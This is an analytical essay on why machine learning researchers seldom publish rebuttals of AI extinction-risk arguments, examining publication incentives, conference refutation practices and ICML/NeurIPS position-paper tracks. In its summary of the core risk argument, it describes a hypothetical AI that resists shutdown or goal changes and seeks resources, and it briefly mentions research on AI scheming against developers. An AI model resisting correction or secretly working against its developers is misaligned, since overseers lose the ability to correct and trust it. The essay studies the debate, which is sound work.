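# Why machine learning researchers rarely publish rebuttals of AI risk arguments: the role of career and publication incentives

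## The missing rebuttals and four explanations for them

An AI risk argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The best-known versions are in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The idea reached a wider public in 2023, when AI experts and public figures signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

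Many machine learning researchers doubt the argument for AI risk, and some have said so to journalists or on social media, but very few have published a careful answer. It isn't obvious why. Perhaps they have answers but see no reward for writing them down, since a paper of this kind may count for nothing with a hiring committee and takes weeks away from experiments. Perhaps they think the argument is too silly to address, have never encountered it in full, or have looked for the flaw and not found one. How much evidence the lack of rebuttals provides about the argument depends on which of these explanations is true.

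### The core argument, and what would count as answering it

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the usual reasoning in five steps. It concerns AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything).

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then tried to eat.
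2. Agents with very different goals would all seek some of the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because those means help with almost any goal. This claim goes by the name of instrumental convergence.
3. An AI that can improve its own intelligence could do so over and over, and leave human ability behind in a fairly short time.
4. When people notice that the AI is not doing what they meant, and try to switch it off or change its goals, it will resist. A machine that is off, or has new goals, cannot achieve its old ones.
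5. A system far better than people at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses in software would win that contest, and people would not get control back.

(There is a separate worry about people who use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. It needs no machine with goals of its own, so an answer to the five steps leaves it untouched.)

A rebuttal is a published text whose author states a specific AI risk argument fairly and explains which step fails and why. A dismissive remark does not count. In a 2024 interview with *El País*, for instance, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and doubted that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She gave her conclusion but only hinted at a reason. She may well have the rest of the reasoning, but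 readers cannot check it from the remark.

By contrast, Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon accept each premise on its own reading, but object that the word "intelligence" changes meaning between them. People who worry about losing control mean something like human intelligence, only more of it, while people who defend the orthogonality thesis mean skill at reaching a given goal, whatever it is.

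If "intelligence" means the human kind throughout the argument, the machine can presumably think about its goals and revise them, as people do, and the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. If it means only skill at reaching goals, the loss of control looks doubtful instead, because a chess program can beat every human and still contain no information about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon anticipate the reply that a superintelligence might be able to revise its goals but not do so. They answer that people do sometimes revise theirs. This seems too weak, since what some humans do is little evidence about every mind that someone could build. Even so, their paper does what a rebuttal should do, because it shows defenders of the risk argument which sentence to attack.

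Both authors worked in a philosophy and ethics group. The puzzle is about the people in the machine learning department.

### How scarce rebuttals are

Complaints about the lack of rebuttals go back some years. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) told an audience of effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and funds some AI risk research, that there was very little substantive written criticism of the case for extinction-level accidents. In Garfinkel's experience, sceptical AI researchers did not take the time to read all of the writing and explain where they disagreed. Many, perhaps most, met a shortened version of the argument and did not pursue it further.

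Garfinkel made the same complaint about the other side, though people quote that less often. In 2018 the published case for the risk consisted mostly of Bostrom's book and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, plus a handful of shorter pieces, and most of it predated the rise of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Working researchers therefore had little to rebut, and what there was seemed rather old-fashioned to them. In July 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* still reported that very few sceptical experts had gone through the arguments point by point. It added that Garfinkel, who by his own description is not a technical researcher, had probably examined them as carefully as almost anyone in the world.

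By 2023 the literature arguing that AI is dangerous had grown, but detailed rebuttals were still missing. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, written after several months of reading and conversation, Nielsen (2023) lists four books that argue for extraordinary risk and reports no sceptical work of similar depth. Nielsen, who had earlier written a textbook on neural networks, did recommend three shorter pieces, a 2019 essay by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun and one piece each by David Krueger and Katja Grace, who both study AI risk. Grace's piece, AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in the argument and warns that a gap may be fillable and that someone may already have filled it. That people worried about the risk also had to write objections to it suggests that sceptics had published few of their own.

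Swoboda and colleagues make the claim about scholarship in particular. They find criticism of AI risk arguments all over the media, in interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts, and hardly any academic publications that develop the criticism rigorously. Müller and Cannon are the exception they name. To fill the gap they collected three popular objections from the press and rebuilt each one as premises and a conclusion:

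- Talk of extinction distracts from the harms that AI does now.
- The real danger is human carelessness and malice, so ordinary measures against those will do.
- People will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI, by not building it, by keeping weapons out of its reach, or by switching it off.

Only the objection about chances to intervene is a direct challenge to the core argument, because it contradicts the claim that the machine would win. The distraction complaint could be correct even if all five steps are sound. Swoboda and colleagues judge that none of the three gives a compelling reason to set the risk aside, but their reply to the switch-off point relies heavily on what a superintelligence could do by definition, which a sceptic might reasonably refuse to grant.

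Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI training. The other six list only university, business-school and military-academy posts. The claim is still convenient for the institute's campaign, and it is based on the authors' own reading rather than a count. Swoboda and colleagues kept the claim in the journal version, published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025.

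*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) provides a count by researchers who regard most talk of AI extinction as speculation that pulls regulators away from present problems. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, the two databases that universities use to rank journals and staff. They found 233 results, 188 after removing duplicates, and kept the 81 that were mainly about AI and existential risk. Critical voices were a "stark exception" among the 81. They mention the philosopher David Thorstad's attack on the assumption of runaway growth in machine intelligence. They conclude that the critics "seem to publish elsewhere".

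"Critical" is a broader term here than "rebuttal", because Bareis and colleagues were looking partly for authors who discuss corporate power and infrastructure. They also searched only for original articles in two databases, while machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so they could have missed a rebuttal. Even so, two teams who disagree about the risk agree that academic criticism of it is rare, which is better evidence than either team's view alone. Most authors in Bareis and colleagues' sample were computer scientists and engineers, so computer scientists can evidently get papers about AI extinction into indexed journals, though those who doubt the risk mostly don't.

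### Four explanations

The incentive explanation is that researchers have answers but don't write them up because doing so can hurt their careers and isn't rewarded. Nielsen suggests a version of this in a footnote, saying that "the sky is not falling" is not an obvious subject for a serious book. Someone who believes that everyone may die has a powerful reason to write, while someone who believes that nothing much will happen has little reason to choose writing over other work.

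The dismissal explanation is that researchers stay silent because they judge the arguments too weak to deserve an answer. Garfinkel's observation that researchers bounce off the arguments fits this. But they often bounced off a summary, so the observation also fits the unfamiliarity explanation, which is that they haven't seen the arguments in their developed form. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Some of the others may know the idea without the name, but it is a central step in the core argument, and it would be hard to read much of the literature without seeing the term. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, similarly argues that many sceptics don't know the literature, or know only its weaker arguments. Yampolskiy is a partisan who compares denial of AI risk to denial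 of climate change, and this diagnosis is convenient for that side.

The remaining, no-answer explanation is that rebuttals are scarce because researchers who look closely find no decisive flaw, or come to agree. But Nielsen thinks that the subject resists decisive argument in both directions. One of his reasons is that any route to extinction a person can describe in detail is, by definition, one that doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. The most worrying routes are therefore the ones that nobody can describe in detail, and nobody can refute those in detail either. For that reason alone, a researcher could fail to find a decisive objection even if the risk argument is wrong.

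These explanations can all be partly true, for different people or for the same person on different days. A change in incentives can help distinguish them.

| Explanation | What to expect when credit for rebuttals rises or a cost falls |
|---|---|
| Incentive | More rebuttals, many of them good, by researchers who had the objection ready |
| Dismissal | Little change for modest rewards; short, confident refutations if the reward is large or the argument starts to affect laws and budgets |
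| Unfamiliarity | More papers, many of them against versions of the argument that its defenders do not hold |
| No-answer | Papers that go after side issues and leave the main steps standing; some would-be critics who change their minds |

The incentive and dismissal rows are the hardest to tell apart, because a big enough prize will also get a rebuttal from an expert who thinks the arguments are too weak to bother with. The rebuttal itself is more informative than the fact that the expert wrote one. If the arguments are weak, an expert should be able to refute them quickly, and the refutation should hold up.

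### When a researcher writes

A simple decision rule makes the incentives explicit. A researcher writes a rebuttal when

$$C + V > O + R + E$$

Here *C* is venue credit, the career value of publishing at a conference or journal that hiring and promotion committees count, and *V* is the value the researcher places on settling the question. On the other side, *O* is opportunity cost, the value of the work the researcher gives up to write the rebuttal. *R* is the risk to reputation, and *E* is friction with an employer.

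Suppose a researcher weighs the benefits and drawbacks of writing a rebuttal in weeks of work, using invented numbers. The rebuttal would take 8 weeks, and the risk to reputation and trouble with the employer would each feel like losing another 2, so the drawbacks total 12. The credit is worth 1 week and the satisfaction of settling the matter 3, so the benefits total only 4 and the researcher does not write it. If a conference offered full credit, worth 8 weeks, the benefits would rise to 11, which is still not enough. If the employer's objections were also removed, the drawbacks would fall to 10 and the researcher would write the rebuttal.

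So a single reform can fail even if incentives fully explain the missing rebuttals. The incentive explanation can still be tested. Researchers differ, and in a large field some should already be close to finding a rebuttal worth writing. If rebuttals really did earn more credit and no additional researchers wrote them, that would count against the explanation.

Two of the rival explanations also fit the rule. Dismissing the arguments lowers *V*, and being unfamiliar with them raises *O* by adding reading. Lack of an answer falls outside the rule, since a researcher with no objection has nothing to submit. *E* can also favor publication, because an employer who fears regulation could welcome a rebuttal. Yampolskiy points out that AI researchers' funding, careers and stock options depend on AI development going ahead without obstruction. That gives them a motive to deny the risk, and one might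 expect it to produce more rebuttals.

### How much the silence tells us

Bayes' rule says how far an observation should shift a belief. What matters is how much likelier the observation is if the belief is true than if it is false. Again with invented numbers: start at even odds on whether a good answer to the core argument exists. Suppose that the incentives are so poor that machine learning researchers would publish no convincing rebuttal 90% of the time even if a good answer were there to find, and 99% of the time if there were none. Then

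$$P(\text{no good answer} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.5}{0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} \approx 0.52$$

The silence has raised the probability that no good answer exists only from 50% to 52%. But suppose universities promoted people for this sort of work, so that a good answer would go unpublished only 20% of the time. The same silence would then raise that probability to 83%. Career incentives therefore affect how strongly the lack of rebuttals supports the argument about extinction.

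However, the lack of rebuttals can't count in the sceptics' favour. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* illustrates this with the wartime suspicion that Japanese Americans were hiding a fifth column, a secret network of saboteurs. Earl Warren seemed to take the lack of sabotage as confirmation that the network existed, but a lack of sabotage is always at least a little likelier if there are no saboteurs. Similarly, a lack of rebuttals is likelier if there is no good answer to the AI risk arguments. Poor incentives can weaken that evidence almost to nothing, but they can't turn it into evidence that a good answer exists.

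A second calculation limits what incentives can explain. Suppose there are 10,000 sceptical researchers, and their incentives are so weak that each has a 0.1% chance of ever writing a rebuttal. The expected number of rebuttals is still 10. If the researchers decide independently, the chance of getting none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. For complete silence to be unsurprising, each researcher's chance would have to fall to about 0.01%, which gives one expected rebuttal and a 37% chance of none.

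Incentives therefore explain a scarcity of rebuttals much more easily than a total absence. Because researchers share conferences, employers and a sense of what serious people work on, a common taboo could keep thousands of them quiet at once. This makes a total absence less improbable than it would be if each decided independently. But a few computer scientists have written rebuttals, and philosophers have written more since Müller and Cannon. If ten people wrote rebuttals and none found a strong objection, poor incentives would do little to explain this, unless they also kept the most capable sceptics from writing.

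## How machine learning conferences treat refutations of any kind

Showing that a well-known machine learning paper is wrong because of a flawed comparison should be far easier to publish than a rebuttal of an AI risk argument. Reviewers know the subject, hardly anyone outside the field cares about the outcome, and a doubtful reader can rerun the experiment. If conferences give little credit even for this kind of refutation, then researchers' silence about AI risk arguments is partly due to how the field treats refutations in general.

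Published machine learning papers contain many mistakes to refute. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 papers. The papers came from NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the three largest machine learning conferences, and from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and the NeurIPS average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The team reviewed 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and judged 263 to be real. Most were minor, but in 31% of the NeurIPS papers the checker flagged at least one that might change a result or mislead a reader.

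### Why conferences don't attach corrections

A journal has permanent editors. If a reader sends them a critical comment, they can publish it with a reply from the original authors, attach a correction to the paper, or retract the paper. Conference chairs select the papers for one year's meeting and then hand over to the next year's chairs, so nobody is responsible for a paper after it is published.

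Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the big conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no way for anyone to attach an erratum. They add that nothing can compel authors to withdraw their work, and that authors rarely volunteer, even when they admit the mistake. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* does require an author who discovers a significant error to tell the chairs and then correct or retract the paper, but only if the discovery comes before the final version is published. The rule applies to authors, so it is little help to anyone else who finds an error.

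Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge a submission on whether the criticism is correct, whether it concerns a central claim, and how influential the criticized work is. The criticized authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the work it criticizes. As a precedent, Schaeffer and colleagues cite the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021. NeurIPS said the scarcity of papers on those subjects was evidence of a lack of incentives. People who favour the incentive explanation make the same inference about AI risk rebuttals. In both cases, though, papers could be scarce for other reasons.

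### What critics do instead

Without such a track, many critics don't publish their criticisms. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a new optimizer, a procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Its inventors reported that it beat the standard optimizer, but they had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher who noticed this said publicly that the field would not value a paper about it, and documented the finding only on Twitter.

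The optimizer appears to be Sophia. *Sophia* (2023) reported training language models twice as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) changed only the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, in an AdamW training recipe that the Sophia team and several others had used. That made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. They then tuned eleven optimizers with equal care. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for the largest models they trained.

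ICLR accepted Wen and colleagues' paper for its 2026 conference, and three of the four authors had worked on Sophia. So the field does reward this kind of correction, at least when it is part of a large experimental study with new findings. But that is a lot of work for someone who only wants to report that one baseline was wrong. Someone with an objection to instrumental convergence can't easily do such a study either, because it is hard to see what the experiment would be.

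Other critics wait until a problem is too large to ignore. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent papers in deep reinforcement learning, some of them six years old, and concluded that many of the reported improvements weren't real. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this as an example of damage that had already happened. It also counts somewhat against their argument, because Agarwal's paper appeared at NeurIPS and won an award.

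At ICLR a critic can post a public comment on OpenReview, the website that hosts the conference's reviews, but even a persuasive comment does not amend the paper. Schaeffer posted one on a 2025 submission that he believed deliberately left out contrary evidence. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviewers, rejected the submission. Someone more senior overruled the area chair, and the paper became a Spotlight, one of the conference's distinctions.

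Researchers can also publish refutations in smaller venues. The online journal *Distill* published a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that fool an image classifier. The critique has about 2% as many citations as the paper. This figure is difficult to interpret because most comments attract far fewer citations than their targets, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't say how a similar critique at a large conference would have done.

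Critics can also publish immediately on blogs and social media, but no independent expert checks what they write there. Schaeffer and colleagues call this "digital frontier justice". Critics with more followers have an advantage, and a criticized author can point out that only one side of the dispute has passed peer review.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because peer-reviewed evidence about critiques after publication is scarce, and that each anecdote probably has another side. Several of them also wrote refutations that they cite as neglected. NeurIPS accepted only 24.5% of main-track papers in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Since most submissions were rejected, a few anecdotes about rejected critiques aren't enough to establish whether critiques are rejected more often than other papers.

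### What happened to a sample refutation

Schaeffer and colleagues released an example of what the new track might publish. *Turning Down the Heat* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) criticizes a paper on min-p sampling that was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a sampler is the rule for picking one. Min-p discards words much less likely than the top candidate and picks at random among the rest. Its inventors reported that this gave better and more varied text than older samplers.

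Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, summarizes the problems with the min-p paper. The inventors left out a third of their human ratings. They also said that people preferred min-p in every setting, based on one test that pooled the settings. When the critics tested the twelve comparisons separately, min-p won five. A method can win a few of twelve comparisons by luck, so the usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Only one comparison passed the resulting threshold of about 0.4%. In a separate experiment, which took about 6,000 GPU hours, the critics gave each sampler the same amount of tuning on a set of maths problems, and the differences mostly disappeared.

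The inventors had also reported that 54,000 GitHub repositories with a total of 1.1 million stars used min-p. They got those figures by searching GitHub for "min-p", which also matches many things unrelated to the sampler. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair had cited the adoption figures as a reason for their high scores. The inventors later withdrew the figures and added the missing ratings, but kept their conclusions, and ICLR did not change the paper's status. The critics wrote to the ICLR chairs, who advised them to post a comment on OpenReview.

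NeurIPS published the proposal for the track among its 2025 position papers (conference papers that argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or result), but reviewers have rejected the sample critique at least twice. Some suggested a workshop or a reproducibility challenge instead, and one thought it a bad idea to "go after" a single paper or group. The critics therefore added a second paper as a case study and reframed the critique as a set of general standards for evaluation. At ICML 2026, a reviewer wrote that the standards were "largely well known" and scored the paper's originality at 1 out of 4. ICML also referred it for an ethics review because it might contain "insinuations of misconduct".

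This is Schaeffer's account, and he chose which remarks to quote. He calls the adoption figures "fabricated", though a careless search would produce the same numbers, and if the paper used similar language, the ethics reviewer had some reason to object. The originality score is harder to dismiss. A refutation applies known standards to a known paper, so a reviewer looking for novelty will usually find little. A rebuttal of an AI risk argument would have the same problem. The ethics referral suggests that critics can risk their reputations even on a subject as apolitical as text sampling.

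### What the conferences have adopted

None of the three big conferences seems to have a refutations track. Schaeffer wrote in April 2026 that the field still had no mechanism for correcting itself. The closest thing is a reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026, which NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes as the first dedicated venue for such work within a major machine learning conference. It grew out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which has invited people to repeat published experiments since 2018 and welcomes careful work equally whether or not it reproduces the original result.

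The announcement supports part of Schaeffer's complaint. According to its writers, novelty, the field's usual measure, does not easily reward reproducibility studies, and researchers put serious effort into them only once they could get publications and recognition for it. The writers have spent years promoting such studies, so they are hardly neutral, but they have also seen who submits and who doesn't.

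The credit is still limited. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, TMLR must first accept a paper, and the paper does not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. The work it examines must have been published in a top machine learning conference or journal in 2025 or later. The call describes this as an experiment. Authors will present the first papers in Sydney between 6 and 13 December 2026, so nobody knows yet how hiring committees will value them.

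NeurIPS also now lets authors label a main-track submission "Negative Results", an option it announced in April (NeurIPS, 2026). Its reviewing guidelines require the result to be surprising, matter to the field, and rest on careful experiments, proofs or both. A report that one team tuned one baseline badly would probably not meet these requirements, and neither would most philosophical objections to AI risk arguments.

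The poor credit that refutations get at conferences should push them onto blogs and social media, which is where the Sophia objection went. Many sceptics about AI risk post there too, but they rarely say which step of the argument fails. This may be partly because refuting an AI risk argument takes more space. "You tuned the baseline badly" is a complete refutation, and other researchers can check it by running the code. An answer to the claim that a machine would resist being switched off takes pages, and no single experiment would settle it. A sceptic therefore has to do much more work for equally little credit. Still, a sceptic with a clear objection could presumably summarise it in a few paragraphs, so the lack of conference credit can't be the whole explanation.

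### A literature outside the conferences

The refutation track that Schaeffer and colleagues propose would do little to encourage rebuttals of AI risk arguments, even if every conference adopted it. It would cover claims in influential machine learning publications, but most of the case for AI risk is in books, reports and forum posts, so a critic would often have no conference paper to refute.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains how this came about. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of AI safety research. Eliezer Yudkowsky started what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute outside any university. David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics considered AI safety "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who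 studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares the suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

Funding and the slow pace of peer review widened the gap. US federal agencies had little interest in funding research on how to make AI act according to human values, so most organizations turned to donors worried about AI risk. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to groups in the area since January 2024. People who expect human-level AI within a few years also don't want to wait for reviewers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world".

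Many of these researchers publish instead on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning well, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia tended to give him three reasons for avoiding machine learning venues: the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. A sceptic could give much the same reasons, except perhaps the first, for not writing a rebuttal. Weak incentives seem to have kept both sides from writing for each other.

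This arrangement makes outside criticism harder. A machine learning researcher who reads only conference papers may never see the full arguments, and one who looks for them must first learn an unfamiliar forum's vocabulary. LessWrong also puts some people off. It hosts posts on transhumanism and on how an AI might reason about other AIs that it only imagines, and Krueger says that some established academics conclude that its users are very confident and know very little. Dismissing the source in this way is easier than finding a mistake in the argument.

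A critic who wants to reply can get a faster and more detailed discussion on LessWrong than at most conferences. But a hiring committee won't count it, and the audience consists largely of people who already take the risk seriously. The Alignment Forum admits only people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and a professional job in the field is not enough. The forum recommends posting good work on LessWrong first, so outsiders can get in, but they have to spend time in a community whose work they may not think is worthwhile.

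Insularity is only a partial excuse, though. A researcher who wanted to find the flaw didn't need a forum account, because anyone could buy Bostrom's book or Russell's, and Russell is a professor at Berkeley.

The separation is also shrinking. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra says the subject is now "super, super hot" in universities. As safety researchers publish more experiments, outsiders have more work that they know how to criticize. Transformer describes a recent paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, with research from 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language. The paper warns that a small group who already expect dangerous AI write most of the scheming papers, and may read too much into what the models do. It calls for better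 evidence on the grounds that the risk deserves serious study, so it does not rebut the argument for AI risk.

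## Position paper tracks at ICML and NeurIPS, 2024 to 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) opened a position paper track in 2024, and NeurIPS opened its own in 2025. Both conferences publish the accepted papers in their proceedings, so a researcher can list one on a CV as an ICML or NeurIPS publication. A hiring committee may still value it less than a main-track paper.

The position paper tracks are the closest thing to an experiment on venue credit. They raised *C*, the credit term in the decision rule, for the whole field at once. If many researchers already had objections to AI risk arguments and lacked only a venue that would give them credit for publishing them, some of those objections should have appeared by now.

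### Rules that a rebuttal would have to meet

In its 2026 call for position papers, ICML welcomes controversial topics and tells reviewers that they need not agree with a position to recommend the paper. The title must state the position, which must be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives". The main text must include an "Alternative Views" section, where the authors describe and answer at least one credible opposing view. Unlike main-track authors, position-paper authors don't have to review other submissions.

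The "Alternative Views" section would make a sceptic do much of what a rebuttal requires. Someone who argues that an AI would not resist being switched off would have to explain why Bostrom or Russell thinks it would. This should keep out dismissive remarks, but only if the reviewers can recognise a straw man. In the 2025 survey, 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. If the same is true of reviewers, the chance that none of three chosen at random has heard of it is 0.79³, or about 49%. The real chance is presumably lower, because conferences try to match reviewers to subjects.

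The claim that AI will not cause human extinction fits poorly with ICML's requirement for a falsifiable position, because only extinction could falsify it. A narrower claim, such as that systems trained with current methods don't acquire a general tendency to keep themselves running, is easier to test. The requirement therefore pushes sceptics to do what a useful rebuttal does anyway, which is to attack one particular step in the risk argument.

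The track suits rebuttals less well in another respect, because ICML wants position papers to be about what should be done. Reviewers check for a "call to action" that specifies who should take which steps. A researcher who has found a flaw in the argument about switching machines off may have nothing to recommend except that colleagues stop worrying about it. This requirement is inconvenient but doesn't prevent rebuttals, since the researcher could ask funders to move their money or conferences to demand better evidence.

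The rules at NeurIPS (2026) are looser. A section on opposing views is optional, and authors can support a position by reasoning alone and use methods from any discipline. NeurIPS expects a position paper to "invite discussion and refutation". Claims about machine learning systems still need a basis in technical research, but the rules would allow a computer scientist to submit a philosophical objection to instrumental convergence.

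### What researchers have published

ICML accepted 73 position papers in 2025, all listed in DBLP's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025). ICML requires authors to state their position in the title, so counting titles is more informative than it would be for ordinary papers. The table below also covers the first 85 entries in the list of accepted papers from ICML (2026), which includes abstracts and is more than twice as long as the 2025 set.

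| Papers | Argue for AI risk | Rebut an AI risk argument | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025, all 73 | 1 | 0 | 72 |
| ICML 2026, first 85 entries | 0 | 0 | 85 |

The rest of the 2026 list could change the second row. For instance, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, another paper from that conference, is on the cautious side, though its title doesn't mention extinction (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026).

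The one paper that argues for AI risk is *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. They argue that people could gradually lose control of their future without any machine seizing power. Companies, governments and cultures now serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and participation, and they would have less reason to do so as AI replaced both. In 2023, co-author David Krueger was collecting safety researchers' excuses for avoiding machine learning venues.

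Sceptics can therefore no longer say that they have no conference paper to refute, and in its 2026 call ICML encouraged authors to browse the 2025 papers for ideas to build on or to oppose. None of the 85 entries from 2026 takes Kulveit and colleagues as its target. (An answer to them would not answer the core argument, which depends on a machine that resists correction.)

Some of the papers that sound sceptical are compatible with the core argument. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a research goal. The core argument is about what would happen if researchers achieved that goal, so someone who believes every step of it could agree with the paper, and might be even keener for researchers to stop.

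Other authors want different priorities. In *AI Researchers Must Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Ted Fujimoto and a co-author write that a focus on superintelligence may not deal adequately with military AI now. This is a mild form of the distraction objection that Swoboda and colleagues found in the press, and it does not challenge any of the five steps.

A few papers in the ICML list for 2026 come closer, because they dispute something that people who worry about AI often assume:

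- Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, in *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, reanalyse a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR found exponential growth since 2019. Ge and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to METR's data and conclude that its steepest point has already passed.
- Wei Liu, Siya Qi and colleagues, in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, look at language models that improve by setting themselves problems and learning from their own attempts. Such systems often stop improving quickly, because they generate more data without generating more that is worth learning.
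- Tom Zahavy, in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that large language models can't invent new explanatory hypotheses, as Einstein did for general relativity, even if they can prove theorems from premises that somebody else supplies.

All three bear on the claim that AI will improve itself far beyond human ability, but none would refute it. Ge and colleagues say they want to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. An S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential for much of its rise, and AI has kept improving rapidly since the paper's January 2026 deadline. Even a real slowdown would only delay the danger, unless progress stopped before machines became much more capable than people.

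Liu and colleagues also describe three ways to keep a self-improving system from stalling, and Zahavy suggests that models that simulate the physical world could supply the missing ability. A defender of the risk argument could agree that both limitations exist and reply that somebody will overcome them. Machine learning researchers tend to treat a limitation as a problem to solve, and a track that rewards a call to action probably strengthens that habit.

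Edward Chang's *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2026) is closer to a rebuttal, but it responds to sceptics who say language models are a dead end for AGI, not to arguments that AGI would be dangerous. Chang argues that these critics blame the models for failures caused by a missing layer of control, which would select and check what the models produce. At least one researcher has therefore used the track to answer an argument about AGI step by step.

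### Sceptical papers on other subjects

Reviewers evidently accept quite a few negative papers, so a dislike of them does not easily explain the absence of rebuttals. In *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, also on ICML's 2026 list, Hans Gundlach, Hrvoje Kukina and colleagues argue that quantum computers are unlikely to matter much to deep learning in the next decade or two. They survey the available algorithms and identify an obstacle in each of three areas. Some algorithms save too few operations to make up for slow quantum hardware, some need a kind of memory that engineers have barely developed, and others work only in special cases.

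A sceptic could write about superintelligence in the same way, though it would be harder because there are no superintelligence algorithms to survey. The conference is clearly willing to publish a paper arguing that a much-discussed technology won't do what people expect.

Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues are more combative in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026). They argue that the text a language model produces before its answer is not a record of thinking, and that researchers who treat it as one do questionable work. The paper was accepted even though many people in its audience would have treated the text this way.

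Both of these papers concern machine learning itself, as do most of the others. Of the 73 titles DBLP lists for 2025, 13 mention benchmarks or evaluation, and two criticize peer review. Researchers given a chance to publish an opinion seem to write mostly about problems they encounter at work.

The tracks are a weaker test of the incentive explanation than they first appear, because they also give credit for position papers on other topics. A researcher can write one about bad benchmarks, for example, without first learning the literature on AI risk. The tracks therefore raised the opportunity cost of a rebuttal (*O* in the decision rule) along with the credit for it. A better test would be a track that accepted only arguments about AI risk.

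Even so, the result counts somewhat against the incentive explanation. In a field this large, a few researchers probably care more about extinction than about benchmarks, and several people who did care wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment. The dismissal explanation fits the result better, because a researcher who finds the subject silly would rather write about something else. The unfamiliarity explanation predicted papers that attack caricatures of the risk argument, and there are none of those either, although reviewers may have rejected them.

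### The odds of acceptance at NeurIPS in 2025

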